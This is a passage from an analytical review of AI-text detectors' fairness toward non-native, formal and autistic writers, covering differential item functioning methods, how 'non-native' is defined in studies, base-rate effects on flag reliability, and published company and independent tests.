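Smirnov's broadest claim is that a detector cannot be both fair to formal writers and good at catching AI models it has never seen, because both results depend on typicality. Part of the argument is mathematical. Let δ be the largest difference between AI texts and formal human texts that any rule based only on typicality can find. Then for every such rule,

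share of AI texts caught − share of formal human texts flagged ≤ δ

If δ is 0.25, a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI texts must also flag at least 65 per cent of formal human texts. Changing the threshold changes both rates but cannot widen the gap between them beyond 25 percentage points. To do better, the detector has to use information other than typicality.

Smirnov tested six families of fixes on three kinds of model, and none has worked so far. One penalized the detector during training for relying on predictability. The detector's AUROC barely fell on familiar AI text, from 0.999 to 0.995, but on text from unfamiliar models it dropped from 0.94 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Another fix erased the typicality direction from the network's representation, and the detector then flagged formal essays more often than before.

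Smirnov also compared 56 published detectors and found a strong negative correlation, −0.85, between fairness to formal writers and success on unfamiliar models. This figure probably overstates the trade-off because the chart leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, and removing them would create or strengthen a negative correlation whatever the true relationship. No detector met Smirnov's definition of both fair and general, but the closest, fakespot, scored 0.995 for generality and missed the fairness cut-off by less than 0.005, so a slightly looser definition would have produced a counterexample.

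The paper limits the claim to cases where both the AI model and the kind of human writing are new to the detector. In those cases, catching 90 per cent of AI text meant flagging 69 per cent of formal human writing, compared with 13 per cent when the human and AI texts came from the same domain. The proofs assume that a single dimension determines which human texts the detector flags, but Smirnov found that this did not hold for a much larger detector built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Moving that detector's threshold alone cut its false positives on *New York Times* articles from 61 to 16 per cent, while it still caught 90 per cent of AI text.

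These limits are consistent with the favourable results on exam essays. The GRE detectors that Hao cites as showing no evidence of bias were trained on essays from the same exam and the same AI model as the test essays. Smirnov's account predicts that detectors will do well in such conditions. It gives much less reason to expect this of a general-purpose detector when both the language model and the assignment are new to it.

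### Matching on typicality

Smirnov's proofs assume that the probability of flagging a human text depends only on the text's typicality, not on who wrote it. Under this assumption, a DIF analysis that matches texts on typicality would find no DIF, however much the false positive rates differ between groups. Matching on perplexity hides a gap in the same way when a detector flags every text below a fixed perplexity.

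Smirnov trained a detector on Chinese text, and it flagged 14.5 per cent of formal texts from Wikipedia and 1.8 per cent of informal texts. Matching the texts on typicality inside the network removed 88.5 per cent of the gap, which shows how much of a gap this kind of matching can hide. Matching on perplexity under an outside model removed 0.7 per cent. If these percentages apply to the 12.7-point difference in flags, about 1.5 points would remain after matching on typicality and 12.6 after matching on perplexity.

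Two auditors could therefore both report that they had matched texts on predictability, yet one could find almost no DIF and the other a great deal, even though the false flags were the same in both audits.

Auditors of a commercial detector usually cannot inspect its network, so they have to measure typicality from outside. The Chinese result suggests that such a measure can miss nearly all of the typicality that affects the detector's score. The gaps against learners that remained after Stowe and colleagues controlled for perplexity could therefore mostly reflect typicality. But Smirnov's matched comparison was between formal and informal writers, so whether typicality explains a gap by first language remains untested.

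### How this fits with studies that find learners at risk

The choice of reference group can reverse the result. Liang and colleagues compared TOEFL essays with less predictable writing by American eighth-graders, while the native speakers in Smirnov's study were students who wrote formal essays. A detector that responded only to how typical a text is could flag the TOEFL essays more often than the eighth-graders' writing but less often than the formal essays, without treating any writer differently because of first language.

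The choice of detector also matters, because in the editing experiment the same change of language helped with some detectors and hurt with others. Leaving aside Binoculars, whose conversion is doubtful, three detectors appear in both that experiment and the regressions by Stowe and colleagues. Editing lowered the flag rates of RADAR and BiScope, which were both harsher on learners than on other pupils in the regressions. It raised the flag rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which was more lenient towards learners. The directions would agree for all three detectors by chance one time in eight, and the two studies may have used different versions of the programs, but the agreement is some evidence that these detectors respond to language itself and not only to differences between the groups.

 

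*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites Cong's (2025) finding that second-language writing becomes less surprising to a language model as the writer's proficiency rises. This fits the ICNALE results, in which Binoculars flagged more proficient learners more often, and the error-filled Czech essays that Al Ali and colleagues studied.

Learners who write correct but plain English are the most exposed to a detector that responds to predictability, and they are also the most likely to be studying at an English-speaking university. A weaker writer could produce similar text in a few minutes by running a draft through a grammar checker. A DIF model should therefore include an interaction between language group and the number of errors in the essay.

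## Where the label "non-native" fails

A writer's language group is harder to determine than the number of errors in an essay. Researchers have sorted writers by school records, exams, workplaces and questionnaires, so the same person can be classified as native in one study and non-native in another.

### What studies record

Stowe and colleagues used school records to identify non-native writers, as did Basu and colleagues. Liang and colleagues relied on TOEFL essays, and *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* used the country of each author's institution. ETS has grouped GRE test takers by whether English is their best language, and Li and Wan used the language environment in which people learned English.

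| Record | Who counts as non-native | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| School status | Pupils whom an American school currently classes as English learners | Former learners count as "other pupils" |
| TOEFL essay | People whose essays appeared on a Chinese forum | The American comparison group may include pupils who speak another language at home |
| Workplace | Authors in countries where English is neither an official nor the majority language | An American working in Berlin counts as non-native, and a Korean working in Boston as native |
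| Best language | People who say that English is not their best language | Someone who learned English at school but now writes best in it counts as native |
| Language environment | Asian writers who learned English as a second or foreign language | Some writers from Singapore may speak mainly English at home |

A scientist who grew up in Lagos speaking English and Yoruba and went to school in English could be labeled native or non-native, depending on the data source. Some American universities would ask for a TOEFL score, and the scientist's essay for that exam would count as non-native writing. On the GRE, the same person could truthfully name English as their best language and count as native. The study of journal abstracts would leave out anything the scientist published from Lagos, because Nigeria has English as an official language but is not one of the five countries the study treats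 as native. The same study would classify the scientist as native after a move to Toronto and as non-native after a move to Berlin.

Speakers of established varieties such as Indian or Nigerian English don't fit neatly into either the native or the non-native group. Many have used English since childhood, and their variety has conventions that may be missing from a detector's training data. Local words might raise a text's perplexity under a language model trained mostly on American English, making some detectors less likely to flag it, while a formal style learned at school might make a flag more likely. Averaging these writers with beginners from Japan or Korea could hide either effect, just as averaging across non-native groups hid e-rater's unusually high scores for GRE essays from mainland China.

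School status has a different weakness, because it changes as pupils' English improves. American schools usually test pupils who speak another language at home, class those with low scores as English learners, and retest them each year until they score high enough to lose the label. The learners in a study are therefore those not yet proficient, while the "other pupils" include some who learned English as a second language and now write it correctly. If detectors falsely flag plain, correct prose most often, the pupils most at risk may be in the comparison group.

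Suppose a detector falsely flags 2 per cent of pupils who grew up with English, 4 per cent of current learners and 8 per cent of former learners. If former learners make up a tenth of the comparison group, that group's false-flag rate is 2.6 per cent. Current learners then appear about 1.5 times as likely as other pupils to be falsely flagged, instead of twice as likely, so the false flags on former learners make the detector look fairer. An analyst can avoid this by putting current and former learners in one group, provided the records show which pupils were once labelled as learners.

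### A sixfold difference that looks twofold

Grouping writers by first language can hide most of a problem, even when the records are accurate. Suppose a detector falsely flags 12 per cent of people who write highly predictable prose and 2 per cent of everyone else, whatever their first language, and that 40 per cent of non-native writers and 10 per cent of native writers write predictable prose. With 1,000 writers in each group, these invented rates produce the following false flags:

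| Style of writing | Non-native writers flagged | Native writers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highly predictable | 48 of 400 (12%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Other | 12 of 600 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All writers | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

A researcher who recorded only first language would report that the detector flags non-native writers twice as often as native ones, but would not see the sixfold difference between styles. The researcher would also be more likely to miss the problem altogether. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, a study needs about 750 people per group if the flag rates are 6 and 3 per cent, but only about 100 per group if they are 12 and 2 per cent.

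The averages are also misleading for individuals. A native writer of predictable prose who faced a misconduct panel could cite only the published error rate of 3 per cent for native writers, which is a quarter of that writer's real risk. The average for non-native writers is three times the real risk for the 600 whose prose is less predictable.

Samuelsen (2005), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Latent Class Perspective*, simulated this kind of dilution on a 20-question test. Each simulated person had a hidden class, which determined how hard certain questions were for that person, and a recorded group, which matched the hidden class only some of the time. At 80 per cent overlap, 80 per cent of each recorded group belonged to the class it stood for. Samuelsen ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on the recorded groups. The table gives the results for 2,000 people in two equal groups,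 with the DIF sizes converted to the ETS scale.

| True size of DIF between hidden classes | Overlap needed for an 80% chance of detection | Overlap needed to reach ETS class C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 100% | Never reaches it |
| 1.88 | 80% | 90% |
| 2.82 | 70% | 80% |

A true difference of 2.82 is nearly twice the minimum for class C, yet an overlap of 70 per cent moved the question down a class. Purifying the matching score helped the test detect more of the affected questions but did not change the apparent size of the DIF.

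In the detector example, the share of writers who produce predictable prose differs by 30 percentage points between the two language groups. An overlap of 65 per cent in Samuelsen's design would produce the same difference (65 − 35 = 30). The twofold gap in flags is still 1.7 on the ETS scale, but only because the underlying sixfold difference, about 4.5 on the same scale, is much larger than any that Samuelsen simulated.

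### Differences among English learners

Samuelsen also analysed a real reading test for English learners, comparing Hispanic with Asian pupils. A statistical model sorted the pupils into classes by their pattern of answers, and 74 per cent of the Hispanic pupils and 83 per cent of the Asian pupils fell into the same class. Any DIF between the two ethnic groups would therefore come from a fairly small number of pupils. The pupils' background information, including home language, country of birth and years of English instruction, did not predict their class.

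Stowe and colleagues provide the best evidence of variation among learners in detector scores. Besides their main regression, they divided the American school essays into 16 groups, one for each combination of gender, race (White or non-White), learner status and economic disadvantage. They compared each group's average score from each detector with the average for all the other essays.

Stowe and colleagues conclude that seven detectors are more likely to misclassify essays by non-White learners, and that only one is more likely to misclassify essays by White learners. Their published results support the conclusion about non-White learners for six of the seven detectors. The seventh, Binoculars, scored only one group of non-White learners significantly differently from other pupils. These were economically disadvantaged boys, and their scores were slightly lower. The MAGE version of DeTeCtive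 had the largest gaps, scoring the four groups of non-White learners 0.15 or 0.16 higher than other pupils on a scale from 0 to 1.

The contrast with White learners is weaker than it looks. Non-White learners wrote 9,443 essays and White learners only 1,221. The White learners' essays are split into four groups averaging about 300 each, so a gap among them would have to be nearly three times as large as one among non-White learners to be statistically significant. Stowe and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of White and non-White learners, which would be the proper test. This part of their analysis also doesn't adjust for essay length or perplexity.

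"Non-White" also combines groups with opposite results. When Stowe and colleagues analysed racial and ethnic groups separately, most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag those by Black pupils. ZipPy's average score was 0.10 higher for the Asian and Pacific Islander group than for everyone else and 0.07 lower for the Black group. Detectors are not given a pupil's race, so these differences must come from something in the essays, such as the influence of a first language, the prompt or the way a school teaches writing.

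### Autistic writers

Some native speakers may also be at risk of a false flag because their style is unusual for other reasons. Several autistic students and academics have said they were wrongly accused of using AI, and some attributed this to their formal or formulaic writing. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector makes the same mistake.

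They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. To separate the groups, they removed posts from the general forums by anyone who had also posted in the autism forums or mentioned autism. They then ran every post through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text.

| Posts tested | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Adjusted odds ratio |
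|---|---|---|---|
| 59,947 posts of varying length | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratios adjust for perplexity, word length, sentence length and whether the post predates 2020. Both are significant, but the larger is only 0.95 on the ETS scale, just inside class A. Posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity than the others, so predictability as usually measured does not explain the difference.

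Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, because the forum somebody posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic. If 80 per cent of the people in the autism forums and 5 per cent of those elsewhere were autistic, a true gap of 0.67 percentage points would appear as 0.5. But the forums also differ in topic, which could widen or narrow the gap, and some posts from after 2020 may contain AI text. The study covers only one old detector. Chambers and Kelley tried another free detector, but it gave identical scores, so it may run the same model.

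### The conditions in which people write

First language may also be a proxy for the conditions in which people write. The non-native writers in detector studies are often exam candidates or people writing formal papers, and both groups must follow rules on structure and length. Kirichenko argues that such rules make prose look more machine-like, whoever wrote it. The evidence is mixed, because changing the brief for machine-written articles moved three of Kirichenko's four scores in one direction and the fourth in the other. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found none that measured the effect of writing conditions separately from the effect of who wrote the text.

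Suppose a detector falsely flags 6 per cent of exam essays and 1 per cent of personal essays, whoever wrote them. If 80 per cent of the non-native texts and 20 per cent of the native texts are exam essays, the false positive rate is 5 per cent for non-native texts and 2 per cent for native texts. A university could reduce the harm by not using the detector on exam essays, but giving non-native students a different threshold would achieve little.

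This explanation cannot account for every reported gap, because the English learners in American schools wrote for the same kind of test as their classmates. The best way to check it would be to have native and non-native writers each produce one text to a strict template and another with no rules, then compare each writer's two texts.

### Testing combinations of groups

Statisticians have several ways to look beyond a single label. Suk and Han (2024), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, extend DAF to people who belong to two or more groups at once. An algorithm shows "interactive DAF" if the effect of one group label depends on another, among people with the same fair attribute, W. For learner status (L) and race (R), a simple version of the regression is

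ln(π / (1 − π)) = β0 + β1W + β2L + β3R + β4(L × R)

where π is the probability of a flag. If β4 is not zero, the effect of being a learner differs between White and non-White pupils.

One of Suk and Han's examples is an algorithm that recommends Colombian pupils for a cash grant. It recommended 59 per cent of girls who were older than usual for their school year, compared with 74 or 75 per cent of younger girls, younger boys and older boys. Checking gender alone or age alone would have understated the older girls' disadvantage. The pattern remained after Suk and Han accounted for family poverty.

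As with uniform DIF, whether race and learner status interact can depend on the scale. Suppose a detector falsely flags 1 per cent of White pupils who are not learners, 2 per cent of White learners, 2 per cent of non-White pupils who are not learners and 4 per cent of non-White learners. Being a learner doubles the rate in both racial groups, so there is no interaction in the ratios. But it adds 1 percentage point for White pupils and 2 for non-White pupils, so there is an interaction in the differences. Suk and Han let researchers choose the measure, so an auditor should choose before seeing the results.

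Testing combinations takes a lot of data. In Suk and Han's simulations, ordinary logistic regression found interactive DAF in 80 per cent of runs with 500 people in each of four subgroups, and in 98 per cent with 1,000 in each. A version that shrinks small effects to zero, which suits studies with many groups, found it in 44 to 48 per cent of runs with 500 and 78 to 83 per cent with 1,000. These rates would be lower if flags were rare. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector would flag only about 12 of the 1,221 essays by White learners in the American school collections.

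### Searching for groups with decision trees

Testing combinations works only for groups the analyst has thought of. Rasch trees search for groups instead. The method fits one IRT model to everybody and checks whether question difficulty changes with any recorded characteristic, such as age or gender. If it does, the method splits the sample where the change is greatest and repeats the check in each part. One tree divides people into women, men under 34 and men over 34.

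*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) applies the same idea to an algorithm's errors. On human-written essays, a detector's error is its score, because the right answer is always 0. To test years of English study, the program would sort the essays by how long each writer had studied English and keep a running total of how far each score is above or below the average. If the total gets further from zero than chance would explain, the detector treats some part of the range differently. FairTree also checks whether scores vary more in one part of the range, since a detector could be right about a group on average but unreliable for its individual members.

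Bias that affects a small group is hard to detect this way. In a simulated sample of 500 people, the better version of FairTree detected a moderate bias in 91 per cent of runs when it affected 100 people, but in only 32 per cent when it affected 50. FairTree can also misidentify the cause of a bias when characteristics are correlated. Debelak simulated an essay scorer that penalised one topic, with boys and girls tending to choose different topics. FairTree detected a bias in every run, but in about a third of them it failed to identify topic as the cause. It could similarly attribute an effect of the assignment to first language if the two were closely linked.

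Searching many possible groups also risks false discoveries. FairTree kept its false alarm rate to about 5 per cent or less by correcting for the number of characteristics it tested. Debelak compared it with an older search program, SliceLine, at a sensitive setting. In samples of 100 people where no group had a problem, SliceLine falsely reported a problem 94 per cent of the time. In very large samples, even FairTree tends to report differences too small to matter.

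### Inferring groups from responses

A tree can split people only by characteristics that somebody recorded. Mixture models need no labels at all, because they infer groups from the pattern of responses. The model assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own set of question difficulties:

Pr(correct) = sum over groups of (share of people in the group × Pr(correct | ability, group))

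The program estimates the size of each group, the item difficulties within it and the probability that each person belongs to it. The analyst then looks for what each group's members have in common.

Cohen and Bolt (2005), in *A Mixture Model Analysis of Differential Item Functioning*, started with questions that showed DIF by gender. They found that a recorded characteristic such as gender is often only very weakly related to the hidden groups for whom the questions work differently. Samuelsen cites 2002 figures from the same researchers, whose model put more than half of the women and nearly 40 per cent of the men in the group their gender would not have predicted.

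*An NCME Instructional Module on Latent DIF Analysis* (Cho, Suh and Lee, 2016) uses a 24-question survey on verbal aggression as an example. Earlier researchers had found DIF by gender in the questions about cursing and scolding. From the answers of 316 people, a mixture model inferred one group more inclined to shout and another more inclined to curse and scold. Group membership had no detectable relationship with gender (p = 0.99).

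These models are difficult to fit and interpret. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and the program can settle on a solution that is not the best one, so Cho and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points. Their attempt to fit three groups failed because the data were too sparse. Group membership can also be uncertain. A person with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 goes into the second group, although the first is almost as likely. In one of Samuelsen's simulated tests, with 500 people and an overlap of 60 per cent, the model detected only three of the six questions with DIF. With 2,000 people it detected all six but falsely identified a seventh.

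A mixture model for detectors would also need many verdicts on each writer. In the example of predictable prose, one essay provides very little information about its writer, because the detector passes 88 per cent of the writers at greatest risk. If each person supplied 12 essays and the verdicts were independent, the detector would flag at least one essay from 78 per cent of the writers with predictable prose and 22 per cent of the others. A university might have 12 essays from each student, but public collections seldom do.

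### The case for keeping the label

Samuelsen quotes an earlier paper's remark that researchers choose groups on "political not psychometric considerations". Political reasons can still be good ones, since laws and complaints procedures deal with groups that people can recognise. The US Civil Rights Act covers national origin as well as race, and in 1974, in *Lau v. Nichols*, the Supreme Court applied it to a school district that had given many Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. Stowe and colleagues note that only two of their four attributes, race and gender, have protected status in the US, so a complaint on behalf of English learners would probably have to rely on national origin. People who write predictable prose would have no comparable claim, even if that description matched the detector's errors better. Members of a group that only a mixture model can identify would not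 know they belonged to it.

A familiar legal test could still fail to protect these writers. Suk and Han describe an "80 per cent rule", which treats it as evidence of adverse impact if the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80 per cent of the other group's. For a detector, the favourable outcome is passing. If 94 per cent of non-native writers and 97 per cent of native writers pass, the ratio is 97 per cent, well above the threshold, although non-native writers are falsely flagged at twice the rate. Even pass rates of 88 and 98 per cent, which correspond to the sixfold difference, would satisfy the rule. A complaint should therefore compare false positive rates.

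Naming the group also makes a gap harder to dismiss. If a company reported only that its detector sometimes flags predictable prose, it could call this a technical limitation without saying whom it affects. A breakdown by first language would show that the detector wrongly flags some groups of students more often than others.

A coarse comparison can reveal real harm even if the label is a poor guide to the cause. Mixing affected and unaffected people usually makes a difference look smaller, so if a detector flags non-native writers twice as often as native writers on the same assignment, some of them probably face a greater disadvantage than the average suggests. Finding little or no gap is less informative. If 15 per cent of non-native writers and 10 per cent of native writers in the earlier example wrote predictable prose, the groups' false positive rates would be 3.5 and 3 per cent. The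 detector would still falsely flag 12 per cent of the writers of predictable prose in each group.

Samuelsen suggests inferring the hidden groups and then showing how the recorded groups correspond to them, which would help people who need the familiar categories. An auditor with too few essays to do this could at least ask writers which languages they spoke at home as children, when they began learning English, which language their schools used, and whether a school ever classed them as English learners. Later researchers could then use the answers to regroup the writers and check whether a reported gap depends on how "non-native" is defined.

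## What can be learned from detectors in use

A university can ask its students which languages they grew up speaking, but it usually cannot find out whether they wrote their essays themselves, so it cannot count false positives. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) recounts that Vanderbilt University had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. The university multiplied that number by Turnitin's stated false positive rate of about 1 per cent, concluded that the detector had wrongly flagged about 750 papers, and switched it off. Because the estimate came entirely from Turnitin's stated rate, nobody at Vanderbilt knew which papers had been wrongly flagged or how many were by non-native writers.

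### Flag rates when authorship is unknown

Suppose a detector has the same error rates for everyone. It flags 1 per cent of human-written texts and 90 per cent of AI-written ones. Native writers used AI to write 10 per cent of their texts, and non-native writers 20 per cent. For 1,000 texts from each group, these invented rates give the following flags:

| Group | AI-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | All texts flagged |
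|---|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 99 (9.9%) |
| Non-native writers | 180 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 188 (18.8%) |

The detector flags non-native writers almost twice as often, although its error rates are identical and it makes one fewer false accusation among them. The university sees only the last column, which depends on three unknown quantities:

flag rate = share AI-written × detection rate + share human-written × false positive rate

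Equal flag rates can also hide different false positive rates. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of AI texts from both groups but wrongly flag 1 per cent of human-written texts by native writers and 10.9 per cent of those by non-native writers. If native writers used AI for 20 per cent of their texts and non-native writers for 10 per cent, the detector would flag 18.8 per cent of each group's texts.

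A DIF analysis of ordinary coursework would have the same problem, and matching on essay quality could make it worse. AI tends to improve essays, so a matched comparison might pair a good essay written by a native writer with an AI-written essay submitted by a non-native writer.

Teachers sometimes have better evidence because they know how a paper was written. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who noticed that Turnitin flagged international students much more often than other students. One of the international students immediately produced drafts and annotated readings. Another had worked with Hahn on the outline and drafts of a paper that Turnitin then marked as mostly AI-written. Those two flags were almost certainly false, but some of the others could have been correct.

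Flags also depend on whose work teachers choose to check. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, warns that a teacher who suspects second-language students of dishonesty may screen them more often. If a detector has a 1 per cent false positive rate for both groups, but a teacher checks 80 per cent of the human-written essays by non-native writers and 20 per cent of those by native writers, it will falsely flag about 8 of every 1,000 such essays written by non-native writers and 2 of every 1,000 written by native writers.

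Some evidence suggests that people's choices affect who is accused. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Yet most of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were less likely to flag essays by Black pupils. Some of the accusations may not have involved a detector.

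### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* shows how old texts can help interpret a detector's flags on new ones. The researchers ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69.3 per cent of international applicants and 38.6 per cent of domestic ones.

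That gap could reflect biased errors, different use of AI, or both. But in the three application cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged only 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of applicants a year. The researchers found no evidence that its false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. Most of the 31-point gap in 2025 therefore probably comes from a difference in AI use.

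The evidence for equal false positive rates is less precise. The early flags include only about 30 applicants, so one group could have had twice the other's rate without the researchers detecting it. People who read a lot of AI prose may also have begun to imitate it since 2022, and essays from 2020 cannot show whether GPTZero now flags their writing.

Language difficulties do not fully explain the international applicants' greater use of AI. AI use differed less between applicants with and without language-test scores than between international and domestic applicants. Within each nationality group, AI use was also about the same at every GRE verbal score level.

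Few surveys separate students by first language. A 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, quoted by Do, found that 94 per cent of UK undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text directly into their submissions rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2026. Neither figure is split between native and non-native writers. Emi writes that second-language students are more likely to use tools such as ChatGPT to improve their writing, but gives no numbers.

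### When AI corrects the English

When a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to improve the English, the result is partly human-written and partly AI-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors respond to such texts. They had the language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts to improve the prose.

Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the polished versions of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. Neither flagged any of the originals. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97 per cent and GPTZero 84 per cent. The polishing went beyond grammar, because the instructions asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human. Karr and colleagues did not compare native with non-native authors.

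Whether these flags are errors depends on what the institution allows. Suppose nobody submits a fully AI-written text, but non-native writers use AI to polish 300 of their 1,000 texts and native writers use it to polish 100 of their 1,000. A detector flags 60 per cent of the polished texts and 1 per cent of the others.

| Rule on AI polishing | False positive rate, non-native writers | False positive rate, native writers |
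|---|---|---|
| Allowed, so a polished text counts as human-written | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| Forbidden, so a polished text counts as AI-written | 1% | 1% |

The flags are the same in both rows. If a university permits language correction but its detector reacts to corrected text, the detector will wrongly flag more of the students who most need the correction.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that universities could protect students who use tools such as Grammarly by setting a strict limit on false positives. Karr and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Pangram's threshold was already strict enough that it flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it still flagged most of the polished ones. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished versions flagged only from 85 to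 80 per cent. Text with lighter corrections might be flagged less often.

Some detectors also have a "mixed" verdict for partly AI-written texts, which covers more kinds of AI use but brings more errors. On the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 0.2–0.5 per cent of applicants each year. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well raised this to 6–12 per cent.

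Pangram has since developed EditLens, a model that scores the extent of AI editing from 0 to 1. An auditor could test it on essays by native and non-native writers that an AI model had edited by known amounts. If lightly edited non-native essays scored higher than equally edited native ones, a rule that allowed "light" assistance would be stricter for non-native writers. Hao cautions that no general method can yet reliably identify texts of mixed origin.

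### How often a flag is right

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. In the first example, where the rate was 1 per cent, 180 of the 188 flags on non-native writers were correct (95.7 per cent). At a rate of 3 per cent, there would be 24 false flags instead of 8, and 180 of 204 flags would be correct (88.2 per cent), so nearly one flagged text in eight would be the student's own work.

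A flag is less reliable where AI use is rare. If invigilators keep the share of AI-written texts down to 1 per cent, a detector with the original error rates will produce 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones per thousand texts.

Detector companies do not always distinguish between these two percentages. Turnitin stated in 2023 that a highlighted sentence had about a 4 per cent chance of being human-written, and called this its sentence-level false positive rate. A false positive rate is instead the percentage of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. If a detector caught 90 per cent of AI-written sentences and 4 per cent of its highlights were wrong, its false positive rate would be about 3.8 per cent if AI wrote half of all sentences, but only 0.2 per cent if AI wrote a twentieth of them.

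False flags also accumulate over a degree. If a student submits 40 essays and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the student has a 33 per cent chance of receiving at least one. Real errors are probably not independent, because a student whose style triggers one false flag may trigger another. Fewer students would then receive a false flag, but some would receive several, and a panel might mistake the repetition for stronger evidence.

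### Equal error rates and equally reliable flags

With equal error rates, flags on the two groups in the first example are not equally reliable. They are correct 95.7 per cent of the time for non-native writers and 90.9 per cent for native writers (90 of 99). The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = (AI-written texts ÷ human-written texts) × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

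The last fraction is 90 for both groups. Native writers submit one AI-written text for every nine human-written ones, so the odds are 90/9, or 10 to 1. Non-native writers submit one for every four, so the odds are 90/4, or 22.5 to 1.

A company could make its flags equally reliable for both groups by lowering the false positive rate for native writers to 0.44 per cent and leaving everything else unchanged. The odds that a flag was correct would then be 22.5 to 1 in both groups, and the company could truthfully advertise equal reliability. But non-native writers who wrote their own essays would be 2.25 times as likely to be falsely flagged as native writers who did the same.

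When native and non-native writers use AI at different rates, a detector with equal error rates for both groups (separation) can give equally reliable flags only if it makes no false positives or catches no AI text. The difference in reliability is small when false positives are very rare. At a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, flags would be correct 99.90 per cent of the time for native writers and 99.96 per cent for non-native writers.

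For a student who did not use AI, the false positive rate is the better measure of fairness, because it does not depend on how many classmates cheated. If a panel trusted flags on international students more because international students use AI more, it would be treating other people's conduct as evidence against the accused.

### The companies' own tests

Three companies have run their own tests on texts of at least 300 words from the same three collections, ASAP, ICNALE and PELIC, and published the false positive rates. GPTZero used a newer release of ASAP than the other two.

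| Company | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin (2023) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram (2025) | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero (2026) | 0 of 5,527 texts | 0 of 4,097 texts |

On texts of 150 to 300 words, Turnitin found a larger gap between native and non-native English writers, and false positive rates significantly above its 1 per cent target. It had already stopped processing texts shorter than 300 words. This minimum protects students who write short answers, but only if their teachers don't turn to another detector.

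Turnitin found no significant bias on longer texts, but its test could have missed a small difference between native and non-native writers. The company sampled up to 2,000 texts per group. With the full 2,000, the difference could plausibly lie between 0.6 percentage points in non-native writers' favour and 0.8 points against them. Most of the non-native texts were short tasks resembling secondary-school essays, because Turnitin had no comparable public collection of full-length university work. According to K-12 Dive, Turnitin said in 2023 that its detector was giving different results in real-world use than in the laboratory.

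Pangram's larger test found 8 false positives in 25,021 learner texts, or 0.032 per cent. At the company's general rate of 0.01 per cent, a sample of that size would produce about 2.5 false positives, and the chance of 8 or more would be about 0.4 per cent. Learners' texts therefore do seem to have had a higher rate, though still a very low one. Emi, who works for Pangram, describes the rate as not significantly higher than the general one.

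Emi says that Pangram kept these collections out of its training data. The company trained the detector on other writing by non-native speakers and on text that AI models were told to write in that style, so the style alone was no longer a useful sign of AI. Pangram has since released newer versions. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an overall false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent, but its summary has no separate figure for non-native writers.

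GPTZero reported in November 2026 that version 5.0 flagged none of 13,461 texts by non-native writers in five learner collections, and none of the 91 TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues had used. The true rate at which it wrongly flags writing of this kind is therefore probably below about 0.02 per cent.

One of GPTZero's methods is to first predict whether a second-language writer probably wrote a text. This could leave fluent non-native writers unprotected if the program doesn't identify them as second-language writers. It could also help somebody evade detection by telling a chatbot to imitate a learner. An audit should therefore check how much AI text the detector catches in each style, as well as how much human text it flags.

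### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, while OriginalityAI flagged 0.11 per cent, GPTZero 0.71 per cent and RoBERTa 95 per cent. Pangram missed between 1 and 3 per cent of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them, while OriginalityAI missed 37 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.

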